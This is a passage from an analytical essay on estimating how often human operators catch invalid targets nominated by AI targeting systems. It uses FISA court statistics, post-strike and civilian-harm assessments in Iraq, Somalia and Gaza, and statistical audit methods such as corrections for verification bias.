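Clarke argues that the government probably filed very few weak warrant requests, because it chooses which cases to bring. Preparing an application takes time, and losing in front of the same judges is embarrassing. Lawyers who have filed thousands of applications know what the court will accept, and the judges commonly indicate how they intend to rule before the government files a final version. The government therefore has little reason to file a request that will fail. Approval rates are similarly high in other proceedings where judges hear only one side. Courts approved 99.93%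 of the 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, and 760 of 763 requests for search warrants with delayed notice in the year to September 2008.

If lawyers hold back weak requests, a high approval rate is poor evidence against the court, but it isn't evidence in the court's favour either. If judges approved everything, lawyers would have no need to hold back weak requests, and the rate would still be close to 100%. Comparing the rate with that for criminal wiretaps has the same weakness, because those judges might be rubber stamps too, an objection Clarke finds credible. Prosecutors also usually introduce the product of a criminal wiretap at trial, where the defendant can challenge it. Targets of foreign-intelligence surveillance rarely get that chance, so mistakes are less likely to come to light.

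The FISA court replied that its published approval rate leaves out most of its work. The *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* by Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explains that the 99% figure counts only final applications. The government normally submits a proposed version at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff lawyer questions the government about it and writes an analysis, and the judge then signals a likely decision. The government may add facts, narrow the request or drop it. Walton wrote that 24.4% of matters between July and September 2013 ended with substantive changes because of the court's inquiries or actions. He added that deciding when a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, "can be a judgment call". More recently, Judge Boasberg put the share of applications needing modification at about 20%, according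 to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

Official statistics now cover both final and proposed applications, and they give very different approval rates for the same year. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025, after modifying eight. The same letter gives the federal courts' own count of proposed applications, which includes physical searches. Of 257 proposals, the judges granted 157 as submitted, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. The approval rate is therefore 100% for final applications. For proposals, it is about 99% if modified and partly denied ones count as approved, and 61% if only those granted unchanged do.

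Even the fuller count has gaps. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes it, treats an application as denied if the government withdraws it after learning that the court would refuse, a case that an ordinary log would miss. The office reported no complete denials in 2024, when the court received 352 applications. In recent years the government has seldom abandoned an application after such a warning, so the court's defence has rested mainly on amendments. But the office counts an amendment only when it changes the order the government requested. If a judge's questions lead the government to supply more evidence for the same order, the office records the application as granted.

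None of these amendment rates is a catch rate. The Administrative Office counts changes such as a shorter period of surveillance, a new reporting requirement and tighter rules for handling the information collected, and a judge can impose all of these on a valid target. The amendments are good evidence that the judges do examine the applications, because a court that alters nearly a third of proposed orders must be reading at least some of them with care. They don't show how many of the people named in the applications should never have been under surveillance, or how many of those the judges noticed.

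The Justice Department's inspector general came closer to answering that question by checking the applications against the evidence behind them. FBI rules known as the Woods Procedures require agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. In 2019 the inspector general found serious errors in four applications aimed at one American during the FBI's investigation of Russian election interference, so his office examined a wider set to see whether the problem was general. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reports that auditors visited eight field offices and selected 29 approved applications from more than 700. The FBI couldn't find the original files for four. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts, averaging about 20 per application.

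The FBI and the Justice Department then reviewed the 29 applications and reported 209 errors in 27 of them to the court, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The department, which had filed the applications, considered four of the errors material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision on probable cause, but concluded that none had undermined a decision. The auditors did not assess materiality or whether the court should have refused any of the 29.

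One of the material errors shows why close reading by a judge might not have helped. An application stated that a target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that the person had made the remarks to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. That evidence was in the government's records. The judge had only the application, relied on the government's word that its facts were sound, and could not have detected the error from the text alone. The judge could have asked for the underlying documents, but nothing in the application gave a particular reason to do so. A targeting officer who approves strikes from a summary is in much the same position. That officer could question many nominations and send a good share of them back, and still approve an invalid target because the summary omitted the fact that mattered.

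The FBI had missed the scale of the problem in its own checks. FBI and Justice Department lawyers had found about 390 problems in 39 of the 42 applications they reviewed from the same eight offices, but FBI headquarters never analysed the results as a whole. The lawyers also told field offices in advance which applications they would review, which gave the offices time to gather missing documents. Horowitz pointed out that the lawyers would therefore find fewer unsupported facts than they would by inspecting the original files.

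These file reviews still leave the court's catch rate unknown. The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgement, so the results can't be scaled up to the thousands of others, and the court had approved all 29. An estimate would require a random sample that also included proposals the court had refused or the government had abandoned, and somebody would have to decide whether each target met the legal standard.

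## Using post-strike assessment as evidence

A strike leaves damage, and often bodies and witnesses, and armed forces employ staff to examine the results. Their findings can prove that particular invalid targets got past review, but they are a limited substitute for the ground truth missing from combat records. The staff collect them for other purposes, never examine nominated targets that reviewers rejected, and often rely on the same intelligence that led to the strike.

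### What the two assessments record

Post-strike assessment begins with battle damage assessment, which American doctrine divides into three phases. Analysts first assess physical damage, comparing images from before and after the strike to see what the weapon hit and how badly. They then judge functional damage, for instance whether a radar can still transmit. Finally, they estimate the effect on a larger system, such as an air-defence network. Staff may also recommend a second strike.

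Civilian harm assessment is a separate process that usually starts when someone alleges harm, such as a survivor, journalist, monitoring group or member of the force. Staff then check whether the force struck the reported place at the reported time and whether the strike probably caused the harm.

Neither process is designed to determine whether the target was valid. Damage analysts take the target's status as given. Confirming that a bomb destroyed the house at the nominated coordinates shows only that the crew hit what the operator approved. In September 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State posted a video of an airstrike destroying what its caption called a car-bomb facility near Mosul. The buildings were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, and the strike killed four members of the family, as Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal recounted in *The Uncounted* (2017), an investigation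 for The New York Times Magazine. An analyst who assessed only the physical damage would have recorded the strike as a success.

A weapon can also land exactly where the pilot intended when the pilot is mistaken about where the target is. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), from the American research organisation CNA, describes a pilot who mistakenly linked information about a threat to the location of civilians and friendly forces, and attacked them.

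Harm assessment comes closer to measuring whether a target was valid, but it records harm to civilians. It counts harm when a strike on a valid target, such as a real commander, kills his neighbours, and it may count none when a strike hits an empty house that analysts mistook for a weapons store.

The result also depends on how much proof the assessors require. US Africa Command confirmed that it struck the Jamaame area of southern Somalia on 14 and 15 November 2025. But it concluded that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths did not meet its standard, a preponderance of the evidence, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, which relays Al Jazeera's reporting. The command did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses. A monitoring network under the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths there between 16 and 18 November, amid ground fighting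 and airstrikes, but its data cannot show which force caused each death. An evaluator should record such a case as unresolved, because recording it as a strike on a valid target would count a lack of evidence in the operator's favour.

### Only struck targets get checked

Strike assessors examine only approved targets. Any invalid target among them is one that the operator missed, so a catch rate calculated from these cases is zero however careful the operator is. This is verification bias, which also occurs in medical research. If doctors perform biopsies only on patients who test positive, they never find the cancers that the test missed, and the test looks better than it is. Strike assessment instead leaves out the invalid targets that the operator caught.

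Suppose the assessors make no mistakes and every approval leads to a strike. Operator A, who catches 40% of invalid targets, approved 60 invalid and 890 valid nominations, so the assessors would find that 6.3% of the targets struck were invalid. They would find the same percentage for a reviewer who catches no invalid targets because he approves everything, if he worked with a better machine and 6.3% of its nominations were invalid.

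Strike assessments are more useful when combined with a count of rejections. Suppose assessments show that operator A approved 60 invalid targets, and A rejected 50 nominations. Even if all 50 were invalid, A would have caught 50 of 110 invalid targets, so A's catch rate can't be above about 45%. The evaluator can calculate this ceiling without knowing what share of all nominations were invalid. Estimating A's actual catch rate requires checking the rejected nominations, which can be done by auditing a sample.

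Forces don't check every strike equally well either. A drone may leave before the smoke clears, and a harm assessment may never begin if nobody manages to make an allegation. In rural Somalia, for example, phone service is unreliable because the militant group al-Shabab makes the local carrier suspend it, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). A force may also skip the check, as sources alleged happened after strikes on low-ranking men marked by Lavender.

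The official American count for 2025 suggests that the Pentagon is much more likely to acknowledge large incidents. It acknowledged 153 civilian deaths that year, not including people killed in its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). More than 140 of them died in two strikes in Yemen, according to *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) by Airwars, a British group that collects local reports of civilian casualties. Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in Yemen from that spring's campaign alone.

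### Checkers who share the strikers' intelligence

Assessors often work from the same drone video, intercepts and identity records as the people who approved the strike. If those records wrongly list a shop as a headquarters, the assessors will report that the strike destroyed a headquarters.

On 1 April 2018 an American strike hit a vehicle near El Buur in central Somalia. Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and, in its assessment, no civilians. The Intercept (2019) reported that the command admitted a year later that the dead included a woman and a child. According to the Pulitzer Center, the strike team had mistaken the two for one adult man and never knew how many people it had killed. The Intercept (2020) found that during the first half of 2019 the command's internal documents listed seven reports alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded,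 but the command acknowledged none for that year. Some of those allegations may have been false, so the gap doesn't measure the command's errors.

Whether a target was valid can remain in dispute years after a strike. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for finding people and vehicles in surveillance footage, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. An evaluator who accepted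 the military's position would score the commander's decision as correct, while one who believed Barakat would score it as a missed invalid target.

Measuring how often a force's assessments are wrong requires investigators who don't depend on its files. Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, soon after Islamic State had lost the territory. They interviewed witnesses, photographed bomb fragments and looked for militant positions nearby. In three areas they tried to identify every strike, 103 in all, and gave the coordinates and date ranges to coalition analysts.

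Khan and Gopal found that one in five of the coalition strikes they surveyed had killed civilians. The coalition's figures implied one in 157, a rate about 31 times lower. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal found no discernible Islamic State target nearby. These strikes were roughly one in ten of the total, which is the survey's closest estimate of the share of invalid targets. That estimate could be too high, because fighters may have left without a trace and witnesses may have had reasons not to mention them. It could also be too low, because it excludes strikes on the wrong building that killed nobody. The three areas surveyed may not represent all of Iraq.

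Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the military's confidential assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, which she described in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), part of a New York Times series. Investigators had visited the site in only one of those cases and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. The military attributed 4% of the casualty incidents to misidentification, the error nearest to approving an invalid target. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The two percentages cover different sets of strikes, and the visited sites were not a random sample. Still, the military's lower figure is consistent with assessors relying on the same intelligence as the operators, which would make a bystander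 easier to notice than a mistaken identity.

### Civilians recorded as militants in Gaza

Mistaken labels matter even more when a force counts the enemy dead from its own commanders' statements. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, collected several accounts of Israeli troops recording dead civilians as militants. An officer testified that their battalion in Rafah had killed about 100 Palestinians and listed them all as terrorists, although only two had been armed. An earlier Haaretz investigation reported that of 200 people the army said a division had killed as terrorists in the Netzarim Corridor, only 10 could be verified as Hamas operatives.

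An intelligence source who accompanied troops told the reporters that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." Itzhak Brik, a retired general, blamed a culture in which commanders measured success by the number killed, which gave them a reason to inflate the count.

These accounts don't yield an error rate. Under the IDF's rule, a member of an armed group is a lawful target whether or not he is carrying a weapon, so being unarmed doesn't prove that a man was an invalid target. The 190 unverified people in the Haaretz case may include fighters whom nobody could identify. Most of these killings also seem to have involved troops on the ground rather than an operator reviewing nominations. The accounts do show that an evaluator shouldn't take the word "terrorist" in a strike log as evidence that the target was valid.

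The army's published totals of militants killed also fell twice. It claimed 13,000 Hamas dead in February 2024 and 12,000 a week later, then 17,000 militants in August and 14,000 in October. A cumulative total falls only if somebody changes the standard of evidence or corrects earlier entries.

An official security source told the reporters that the method had changed. Early figures relied on commanders' reports of how many terrorists they had killed. The Military Intelligence Directorate later built a person-by-person database in which a specific piece of intelligence supports each death that the army considers certain.

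### The database and the 83% figure

The database names 47,653 people whom the directorate considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the intelligence sources, the army compiled the list from the groups' own captured documents, which the reporters could not verify. In May 2025 the database listed 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in total. The Gaza Health Ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths overall. By these figures, 17% of the dead were militants and 83% were civilians. Counting only the certain militant deaths raises the civilian share to 86%.

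Mohr (2025), in *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data*, set out five objections from Salo Aizenberg of HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media-monitoring group:

- The Health Ministry's total includes natural deaths and people killed by Hamas.
- The list covers the military wings but not the political ones.
- It leaves out members of smaller armed groups.
- It omits recruits who joined during the war and died before Israel obtained documents naming them.
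- It counts only the dead whom the army could identify by name, and treats the rest as civilians.

The intelligence sources made some of the same points, telling the reporters that the true number of dead militants was probably higher than 8,900 because the database omits unidentified operatives and people who fought without being members.

Removing 5,000 deaths from the total would raise the militants' share only from 17% to 18.5%. To reach the ratio of two civilians per militant that an army spokesman gave in December 2023, about 17,700 of the 53,000 dead would have to be militants. The omitted groups would need to account for about 8,800 of them, nearly as many as the database itself contains. That isn't impossible, but the critics gave no count of these groups. The total may also be too low, since studies suggest that the Health Ministry has missed many deaths, perhaps tens of thousands.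 Adding them would lower the militants' share only if militants made up less than 17% of the missed deaths.

The objection about political wings is a dispute over who counts as a valid target. Israel considers Hamas mayors and ministers legitimate targets, but the reporters say international law forbids attacking them.

The army's first reply, in July 2025, did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later it told the Guardian that it wanted to rephrase its answer. It then called the figures incorrect and said they did not reflect the data in its systems, but it gave no alternative number and did not immediately explain the change.

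### A casualty ratio is not a measure of target validity

Even an exact figure of 17% would reveal little about whether operators approved valid targets, because it counts targets together with everyone else the strikes kill. The table shows three hypothetical sets of 100 strikes. Each strike kills the one person it was aimed at, and none of the bystanders are militants.

| | Valid targets | Bystanders killed per strike | Total killed | Militants among the dead |
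|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every target valid | 100 | 5 | 600 | 17% |
| Half the targets valid | 50 | 2 | 300 | 17% |
| Few targets valid | 17 | 0 | 100 | 17% |

In the first row, the operators approved no invalid targets, though their strikes would raise grave questions about proportionality. In the last row, the strikes killed no bystanders, but 83 of the 100 targets were invalid. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whom each strike targeted. The database totals don't link deaths to strikes, and the deaths in Gaza include many people killed by ground troops or in attacks on buildings.

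The list of names could be more useful than the totals. An evaluator with access to it could look up each person whom operators approved as a target. This would replace the approving officer's label with a separate judgement, provided the nominations hadn't come from the list. If the list and the nominations came from the same captured documents, an error in the documents would appear in both.

### Correcting for an assessor's errors

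An imperfect assessment can still give a usable estimate if the evaluator knows how often the assessor errs. In epidemiology, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (1978) showed how to estimate the true share of sick people from the share who test positive.

For strikes, two error rates matter. The assessor's detection rate is the share of invalid targets that the assessor labels invalid. The false-label rate is the share of valid targets that the assessor also labels invalid. Then:

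share labelled invalid = true invalid share × detection rate + (1 − true invalid share) × false-label rate

This is the identity for an operator's rejection rate, with the assessor now in the operator's place and struck targets in place of nominations. Here the two error rates are known, so only the true share is missing:

true invalid share = (share labelled invalid − false-label rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-label rate)

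Suppose an assessor who detects 30% of invalid targets and mislabels 1% of valid ones examines Operator A's 950 strikes, of which 60 hit invalid targets. The assessor labels about 27 targets invalid, or 2.84%, including 18 that are invalid and about 9 that are valid. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 29%, the difference between the assessor's two rates, gives 6.3%, or 60 strikes, which is the true number. The uncorrected count is less than half of that.

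The correction also magnifies random error, here by a factor of about 3.4. With 27 labels, the 95% interval from chance alone is roughly 17 to 37, which becomes 26 to 95 invalid strikes after correction. The ceiling on A's catch rate could then be anywhere from 34% to 66%.

Wrong error rates distort the estimate more. An evaluator who assumes that the assessor detects 80% of invalid targets will estimate 22 invalid strikes instead of 60. One who assumes a 3% false-label rate will get a negative estimate, a sign that the assumed rates can't be right.

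The assessor's detection rate must also apply to the invalid targets that operators let through, which are the hardest to recognise. Suppose that half of the 100 invalid nominations sent to A contain obvious errors and half contain hidden ones. An assessor with the same files would spot 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hidden ones, or 45% overall. But A has already rejected 36 of the obvious cases and 4 of the hidden ones, and the assessor spots only about 16 of the remaining 60, or 26%. Correcting with the overall rate of 45% therefore gives an estimate of about 35 invalid strikes instead of 60. This makes A look better at catching invalid targets than it is, because the assessor tends to miss the same errors.

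Investigators with independent evidence would have to re-examine a sample of struck sites, including some that the official assessors had cleared, to find the assessors' true detection rate. Khan and Gopal's work gives a rough estimate of this rate for civilian harm. If the areas they studied were typical of Iraq, the coalition had recognised only about 3% of the strikes that killed civilians. At that rate, each confirmed case stands for about 31 such strikes, so a single mistaken confirmation would badly distort the estimate. When assessors miss this many cases, it is better to abandon the official labels and estimate directly from the site visits.

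### Somalia before and after Project Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept jointly published an attempt to learn about AI targeting from outcomes alone. Shabibi compared American strikes in Somalia during the two years before and after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven's software at Baledogle airbase. The December 2017 date comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which are enough to calculate deaths per strike.

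| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths come from the higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes with casualties also rose, but there were only about 9 such strikes before and a little over 30 after, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

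Several other things also changed around the time Maven arrived. Shortly before, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors.

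Even if Maven had been the only change, the comparison wouldn't isolate the approver's effect. Suppose the share of struck targets that were invalid rose from 6% to 10%. That could happen with Operator A behaving the same way, if the invalid share of nominations went from 10% to about 15%. It could also happen if the machine stayed the same and Operator B, who rejects at random, replaced Operator A. Manson wrote that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Poor detection might send more invalid nominations to the approver, but those figures aren't specific to Somalia.

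The records also have weaknesses. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the organization collecting the data changed partway through the second period. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* cautions that it is hard to know whose strike a local report describes because several forces operate in Somalia.

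A stronger design would compare Somalia with a place where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven did not arrive. Iraq and Syria don't meet that condition because, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven reached them in the same month as Somalia. Comparing strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't within Somalia isn't possible either, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi acknowledged the other factors and called it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from the available cases. The data fit his narrower claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either.

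### The Pentagon's loss of harm-tracking capacity

Improving post-strike evidence requires staff to collect it and a common place to store it, and the Pentagon has cut back on both. In 2022 it adopted an action plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of fiscal year 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the department had fully met none of the objectives.

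The inspector general found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had hired dedicated staff, opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and built a data platform for civilian harm, due to enter use that October. Some delays predated the change of administration. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee didn't assign offices to lead the actions until December 2024.

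In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Army secretary proposed major changes to the programme. By April 2026 the defence secretary had not announced a decision, but the department had stopped funding the data platform, the steering committee had stopped meeting, and many specialist staff had left or moved to other work. An official at one combatant command said the command had lost most of its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. The inspector general concluded that the department might not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. The under secretary for policy rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law, and said reviews were under way.

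Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Wes Bryant, who headed harm assessments at the Center of Excellence until the Pentagon forced him out, called the inspector general's report a whitewash that understated the cuts. Analysts writing for Just Security noted doubts about the inspector general's political independence, but found that much of the report agreed with earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group. The Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays reporting by The Intercept.

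For measuring operators, the loss of the platform is probably the most serious. A common database would have let evaluators compare assessments across commands, and perhaps match them with the original nominations. Its absence may already limit what commanders can check. On 14 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who oversees American operations in Iran, told senators that the Minab school was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of after more than 13,600 strikes, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Asked about reports of strikes on 22 schools and several hospitals, he said there was no way to corroborate them. Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents in Iran, though some may not be American because Israel was also bombing the country.

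Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to Truthout, personnel also use Palantir's Maven Smart System to assess who and what is near a potential target. If the military relied on Maven both to nominate targets and to judge what surrounded them, an out-of-date record could cause errors in both steps. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, reported that by August the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the programme.

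## Auditing samples of approved and rejected nominations

To estimate a catch rate from real decisions, an evaluator needs to know what share of approved nominations and what share of rejected nominations were invalid. Nobody can investigate every case thoroughly, but a random sample from each group is enough to estimate both shares, as long as the list of nominations is complete and the auditors don't know what the operator decided.

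### Listing the decisions and drawing the sample

The list should contain every nomination that reached the operator in the chosen period, including approved targets that lapsed because no aircraft was free, files the operator sent back with questions, and nominations an analyst withdrew after a phone call. Leaving out the withdrawn ones could remove most of an operator's catches. A man who came up for decision three times should be listed three times, because the operator made three decisions.

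Somebody outside the targeting unit should then finalize the list and draw files from it at random, without telling the unit which ones to expect. Checks on American surveillance applications did not meet these conditions, because the inspector general's staff chose 29 applications by judgement and the FBI's own reviewers announced their choices in advance. +972's sources described a sample check of Lavender's output, which could at best estimate the share of invalid targets, not how well officers caught them.

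A single random sample of 100 from Operator A's 1,000 nominations would contain about five rejections. Sampling the two groups separately is better, for example by taking all 50 rejections and one in five approvals. The unequal rates don't bias the estimates if the auditors know them, because they can count each sampled approval as five.

### Judging each case blind

Auditors judge each sampled nomination against the written standard, using the best evidence now available about the facts when the operator decided. They should not know whether the operator approved it, because they may then defer to a colleague, or judge the operator more harshly because the strike killed a family.

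Hiding the original decision from reviewers is difficult when the evidence includes a photograph of a crater, which suggests that the nomination was approved. One team can collect the evidence and rewrite it as statements about the target's status, such as "a payroll record from March lists him as a police clerk", and a second team can then use those statements to judge whether the target was valid.

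Rejected nominations are easier to audit because no strike has destroyed the target. The house is still standing and the man may still be alive, so auditors can order new images or see whether he reports to a brigade. They can do the same for approved targets that lapsed without a strike. The new evidence must show whether the target was valid on the original date, since a man may have joined the armed wing a month after the operator correctly rejected him. Watching him for longer is also an intrusion if he is a civilian.

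People killed after an approval leave different evidence from people whose nominations were rejected. An armed group may publish a notice mourning a dead man as its fighter, but nothing similar will exist for a valid target whom the operator rejected. Medical statisticians call the use of different checks for different cases differential verification. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere et al., 2019), a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect standard, found three statistical methods for handling it. Ignoring it can distort the estimated catch rate. If the auditors recognise 90% of the invalid targets among Operator A's rejections but only half of those among the approvals, they will estimate A's catch rate at 55% when the true rate is 40%.

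Having a second reviewer read every file and sending the auditors only the disagreements saves work, but it can bias the estimated catch rate. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that statisticians generally advise against this method, known in medicine as discrepancy analysis, for that reason. If the second reviewer also approved 50 of the 60 invalid targets that A missed, the auditors would see only the other 10, and A's catch rate would appear to be 80%.

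### From two shares to a catch rate

Let e be the share of approved nominations that are invalid, and f the share of rejected nominations that are invalid. The invalid targets that the operator missed, as a share of all nominations, equal the approval rate times e. The ones the operator caught equal the rejection rate times f. Every invalid nomination falls into one of these two groups, so:

invalid share = approval rate × e + rejection rate × f

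catch rate = rejection rate × f ÷ invalid share

wrongful-rejection rate = rejection rate × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − invalid share)

Operator A approved 95% of nominations. For this operator, e is 60/950 = 6.3% and f is 40/50 = 80%. The invalid share is therefore 0.95 × 0.063 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 10%. The catch rate is 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 40%, and the wrongful-rejection rate is 0.05 × 0.20 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1%. These match the true figures in the first table, and d′ and c follow from them as before.

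The approval rate comes from the complete list, so only e and f have sampling error. If the auditors know their own error rates, they can correct e and f separately, as with strike assessors, before putting them into the formulas.

### Five rejections or 460 strikes

An operator who works at chance rejects the same proportion of invalid and valid nominations, so the invalid share is the same among approved nominations (e) as among rejected ones (f). For Operator B, who rejects 5% of both valid and invalid nominations, e and f are both 10%. If an operator has any ability to tell invalid nominations from valid ones, f is larger than e.

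Nearly all of that difference appears among the rejections. Operator A's f is 70 percentage points above the overall invalid share of 10%, while e is only 3.7 points below it. The first gap is 19 times the second because there are 19 approvals for every rejection, and each extra invalid target among the rejections means one fewer among the approvals.

Suppose an evaluator knows that 10% of nominations are invalid and wants to tell A from B. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the evaluator would need about 460 perfectly verified strikes to distinguish A's 6.3% invalid rate from B's 10%. Five verified rejections would be enough, because at least three of the five will be invalid about 94% of the time if the operator is A and less than 1% of the time if it is B.

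The advantage also holds for weaker operators. In the earlier table, the reviewer who catches 10% of invalid targets while working with a poor machine has an e of 28% and an f of 60%, when 30% of all nominations are invalid. Distinguishing that reviewer from chance would take a sample of about 6,500 strikes or about 19 rejections.

All this assumes that the invalid share of nominations is known. Without it, a sample of strikes alone can't show how well an operator catches invalid targets, and neither can a sample of rejections alone. If four out of five rejections are invalid, the operator might be choosing at random while the machine is wrong 80% of the time. Checking 20 approvals would show whether this is so, because about 16 of them would then be invalid, compared with one or two for Operator A.

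### Estimating the size of the catch rate

The approvals matter much more for estimating how many invalid targets get through. Suppose the auditors verify all 50 of A's rejections and find 40 invalid, then verify 190 of the 950 approvals and find 12 invalid. They would estimate 60 missed invalid targets and a catch rate of 40%. But 12 cases out of 190 are compatible with a true e from about 3.7% to 10.7%, or between 35 and 102 missed targets. The 95% interval for the catch rate is therefore roughly 28% to 54%.

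If every rejection is verified, narrowing the margin to 10 points either side would take about 330 verified approvals. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 1,300, which is more than A's record contains. For the same e, these numbers hardly depend on the total number of nominations, so 330 random approvals out of 50,000 give almost the same precision as 330 out of 5,000.

Dividing the approvals into groups before sampling, called stratifying, can reduce the number that auditors need to review. Suppose 700 of A's approvals were sites that other staff had already verified, 7 of them invalid, and 250 were newly identified people, 53 of them invalid. Sampling about 113 of the people and 77 of the sites cuts the margin of error on the number of missed targets from about 33 to about 24. Without stratifying, auditors would need to sample about 340 approvals instead of 190 to get the same margin.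 To calculate the overall catch rate, they add up the estimated numbers of caught and missed targets across the groups, then divide the number caught by the total of both. Averaging the groups' catch rates would give too much weight to groups with few invalid targets.

Errors that come in batches make the estimate less precise. One informant's grudge or one outdated map can produce dozens of invalid nominations, so auditors learn less from ten cases with the same source than from ten unrelated ones. If the sampled approvals fall into groups of five that share a source, and the correlation within each group is 0.2, then a sample of 190 gives only about as much precision as 106 independent cases. Auditors have to widen the confidence interval accordingly, which requires knowing the source of each nomination.

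### Verification bias and the Begg–Greenes correction

Random sampling from both groups prevents verification bias, which medical researchers usually have to correct after collecting their data. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the bias with a hypothetical scan for cancer. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have normal scans, but only 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

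If we count only the 55 confirmed cancers, the scan appears to have caught 50, or 91%. The standard correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 such patients. One-eighth of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

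This is the same calculation as the audit estimator, with an abnormal scan in place of a rejection. In targeting, where the unchecked cases are mostly rejections, the correction usually raises the catch rate. If auditors had verified all 950 of A's approvals but only five rejections, four of them invalid, a raw count would give a catch rate of 4 out of 64, or 6%, while the correction would recover the true 40%.

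The correction works only if the checked cases in each group resemble the unchecked ones, a condition known as missing at random. Strike records often violate this condition because harm assessments depend on allegations, which are more likely after a strike on a civilian's home. Suppose assessors checked 24 of the 60 invalid targets that A approved and 71 of the 890 valid ones. About a quarter of the checked cases would be invalid, so the correction would estimate 240 missed targets instead of 60 and put A's catch rate at 14%.

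Umemneku Chikere and colleagues counted 48 methods for correcting this kind of bias. Some drop the missing-at-random condition, but they must instead assume something about how the chance of being checked depends on the truth, which can't be learned from the checked cases. An auditor who samples at random doesn't need that assumption.

### When auditors find few missed cases

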